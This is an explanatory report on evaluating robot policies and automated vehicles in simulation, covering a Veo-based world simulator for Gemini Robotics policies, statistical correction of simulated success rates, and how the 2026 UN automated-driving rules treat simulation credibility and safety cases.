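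This second measure comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tests that Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues published in 2024. They copied the starting positions from earlier tests of real robots, tuned the simulation to match, and used it to evaluate policies trained only on real robot data. Matching a simulated scene to a real one this closely can take months of skilled work.

### Testing Gemini robots in generated video

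A world model could avoid most of that work because it needs only an image of the scene. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model takes camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates what four cameras would see next. The policy plans its next movement from these generated images, so the test is closed-loop.

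The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes in a particular compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had typos or were in another language. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Including the later tests, the study used more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

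The generated videos ranked the eight versions accurately but gave lower success rates than the real trials. With 80 real trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so neither the videos nor the real trials could reliably order two versions 5 points apart. All eight were also versions of the same model, which makes them easier to rank, as the example of policy D shows.

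Choromanski and colleagues next tested unfamiliar conditions. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then set up the same scenes with real objects. In the videos, as in the real tests, the soft toys affected the best policy least, the cloth more and the new object most. The correlation with real success rates was 0.86 and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06, though both figures rest on only a few conditions. All the policies did badly at handling new objects, which made it hard to tell the policies apart.

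The videos also gave clues about why a policy failed. When asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, an object from its training. A success rate alone wouldn't have distinguished this mistake from a clumsy grip.

The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. In one simulated video, someone asked the robot to grab a red block quickly, and it touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying inside. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that the method can find real hazards, but the study gives only examples, not the share of predicted hazards that turned out to be real.

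Veo still has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Its eight-second videos are also too short for many household jobs. Choromanski and colleagues say two other 2025 systems, Ctrl-World and WorldGym, give useful evidence about both real success rates and rankings, but on tasks similar to those in the training data.

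### Correcting a simulated success rate

Developers can correct the success rate from a biased simulator by repeating some of its tests on a real robot. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated runs. The developer repeats 50 of those runs on the real robot, which succeeds in 35. The simulated robot succeeded in 30 of the same 50. The real robot's success rate is 10 percentage points higher, so the corrected success rate is 70%.

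The gain in precision depends on how well the simulated and real results agree run by run. If the only disagreements are five runs in which the real robot succeeded and the simulated one failed, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The standard error from the 50 real trials alone would be 6.5 points, so adding the simulation reduces it about as much as doubling the number of real trials would.

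But suppose the results disagree in 19 of the 50 runs, with the real robot doing better in 12 and the simulated one in 7. The correction is still 10 points, but its standard error rises to almost 9 points. The developer would do better to use only the 50 real trials. A high correlation between simulated and real results across policies doesn't rule this out, because it compares averages, not individual runs.

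For cars, comparing simulated and real rates of hard braking serves a similar purpose. A fleet can supply the data within days, but matching rates wouldn't prove that the simulator is accurate for crashes.

### What the UN rules of 2026 require

Regulators now have to decide how much simulated evidence to accept. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

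The first is a Global Technical Regulation. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted for it and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It doesn't become national law automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, and must give the forum a reason if it can't.

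The second text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. It is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

The rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* summarises what a manufacturer has to provide:

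- An audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life.
- Evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, with virtual tools that meet credibility criteria.
- Monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service, with recorded data that regulators can examine.

A manufacturer combines this evidence in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. For example, the claim that a car handles freeway closures might rest on 5,000 simulated closures, 40 track runs showing that the simulator represents cones accurately, and reports from cars already on the road. If the track runs instead showed that the car detects cones much later than in simulation, the manufacturer could not rely on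 the 5,000 simulations.

### What makes a virtual test credible

The credibility requirements mostly concern knowing and documenting a simulator's errors. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London of the simulator company rFpro, describes the requirements in the draft Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers must state what their simulation tools are suitable for, along with the tools' limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate numerical errors, compare simulated results with real ones and explain any discrepancies. The draft sets no minimum level of accuracy, but the quality of the simulation must be proportionate to the risk.

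A manufacturer using Fremont and colleagues' simulator, for example, would have to report that the simulated car turned too sharply and that its closest distance to a pedestrian could be several metres off. It could reasonably use the simulator to choose which cases to test on the track, but not to claim that the car always stays 3 metres from pedestrians.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes passages of Regulation 185 under which assessors check whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Manufacturers must explain how they chose their scenarios, including those at the edge of the operational design domain, and give their coverage metrics and targets. Foretellix, which sells software for this purpose, presents the requirement as a major change. But manufacturers propose the metrics and targets themselves, so an assessor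 has to notice if these leave out a hazard such as deep water.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left open how to define levels of credibility and how to deal with uncertainty and safety margins. Officials are drafting guidance for the new rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists simulation credibility among its subjects. ISO is preparing a standard for assessing virtual test environments, but it will not cover validating individual sensor or vehicle models. Those models determine how well a simulator reproduces sensor appearance and physics, two of the four sources of the gap.

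### Audits or fixed tests

A co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said in March 2026 that the rules relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific, with a formula for cut-ins.

Carmakers and their suppliers support the new approach because it leaves room for different designs. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Fixed tests are a weak check on a system that has to work in an open world, because developers know the tests in advance and can tune their software to them. A car can pass every test and still drive past a stopped school bus. Waymo's school-bus fault was introduced by a software update, so a test passed before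 the first sale would not have caught it.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argues that safety cases are useful but not enough. It wants objective criteria for deciding whether a system matches a competent and careful driver, and independent assessment of each safety case. It warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in after a problem appears. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report miles driven, because regulators can't judge a crash count without knowing the mileage.

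The objection is reasonable because the same manufacturer chooses the scenarios, builds or buys the simulator, sets the coverage target and writes the safety case. Even an honest team can make the same mistake in all four. It is also hard to compare two manufacturers' cars when their safety cases have no common pass marks.

Regulators can combine physical and virtual tests. UN rules for driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, contain one annex specifying physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual ones. The new rules also allow assessors to run their own confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal explaining this provision, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice of scenarios depends on the system, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and the tests may be virtual. However, a confirmatory test run in the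 manufacturer's simulator will repeat any error in that simulator's physics or sensor models.

A stronger check would combine a fixed procedure with scenarios that the manufacturer doesn't know in advance. The assessor could draw 30 scenarios at random from those the car passes in simulation and run them on a track. If a manufacturer's claim that 98% of simulated passes are also real passes were true, four or more failures would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The assessor could therefore reject the claim after four failures. No failures in 30 would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Regulators could set the same pass mark for every manufacturer without publishing scenarios for them to practise.
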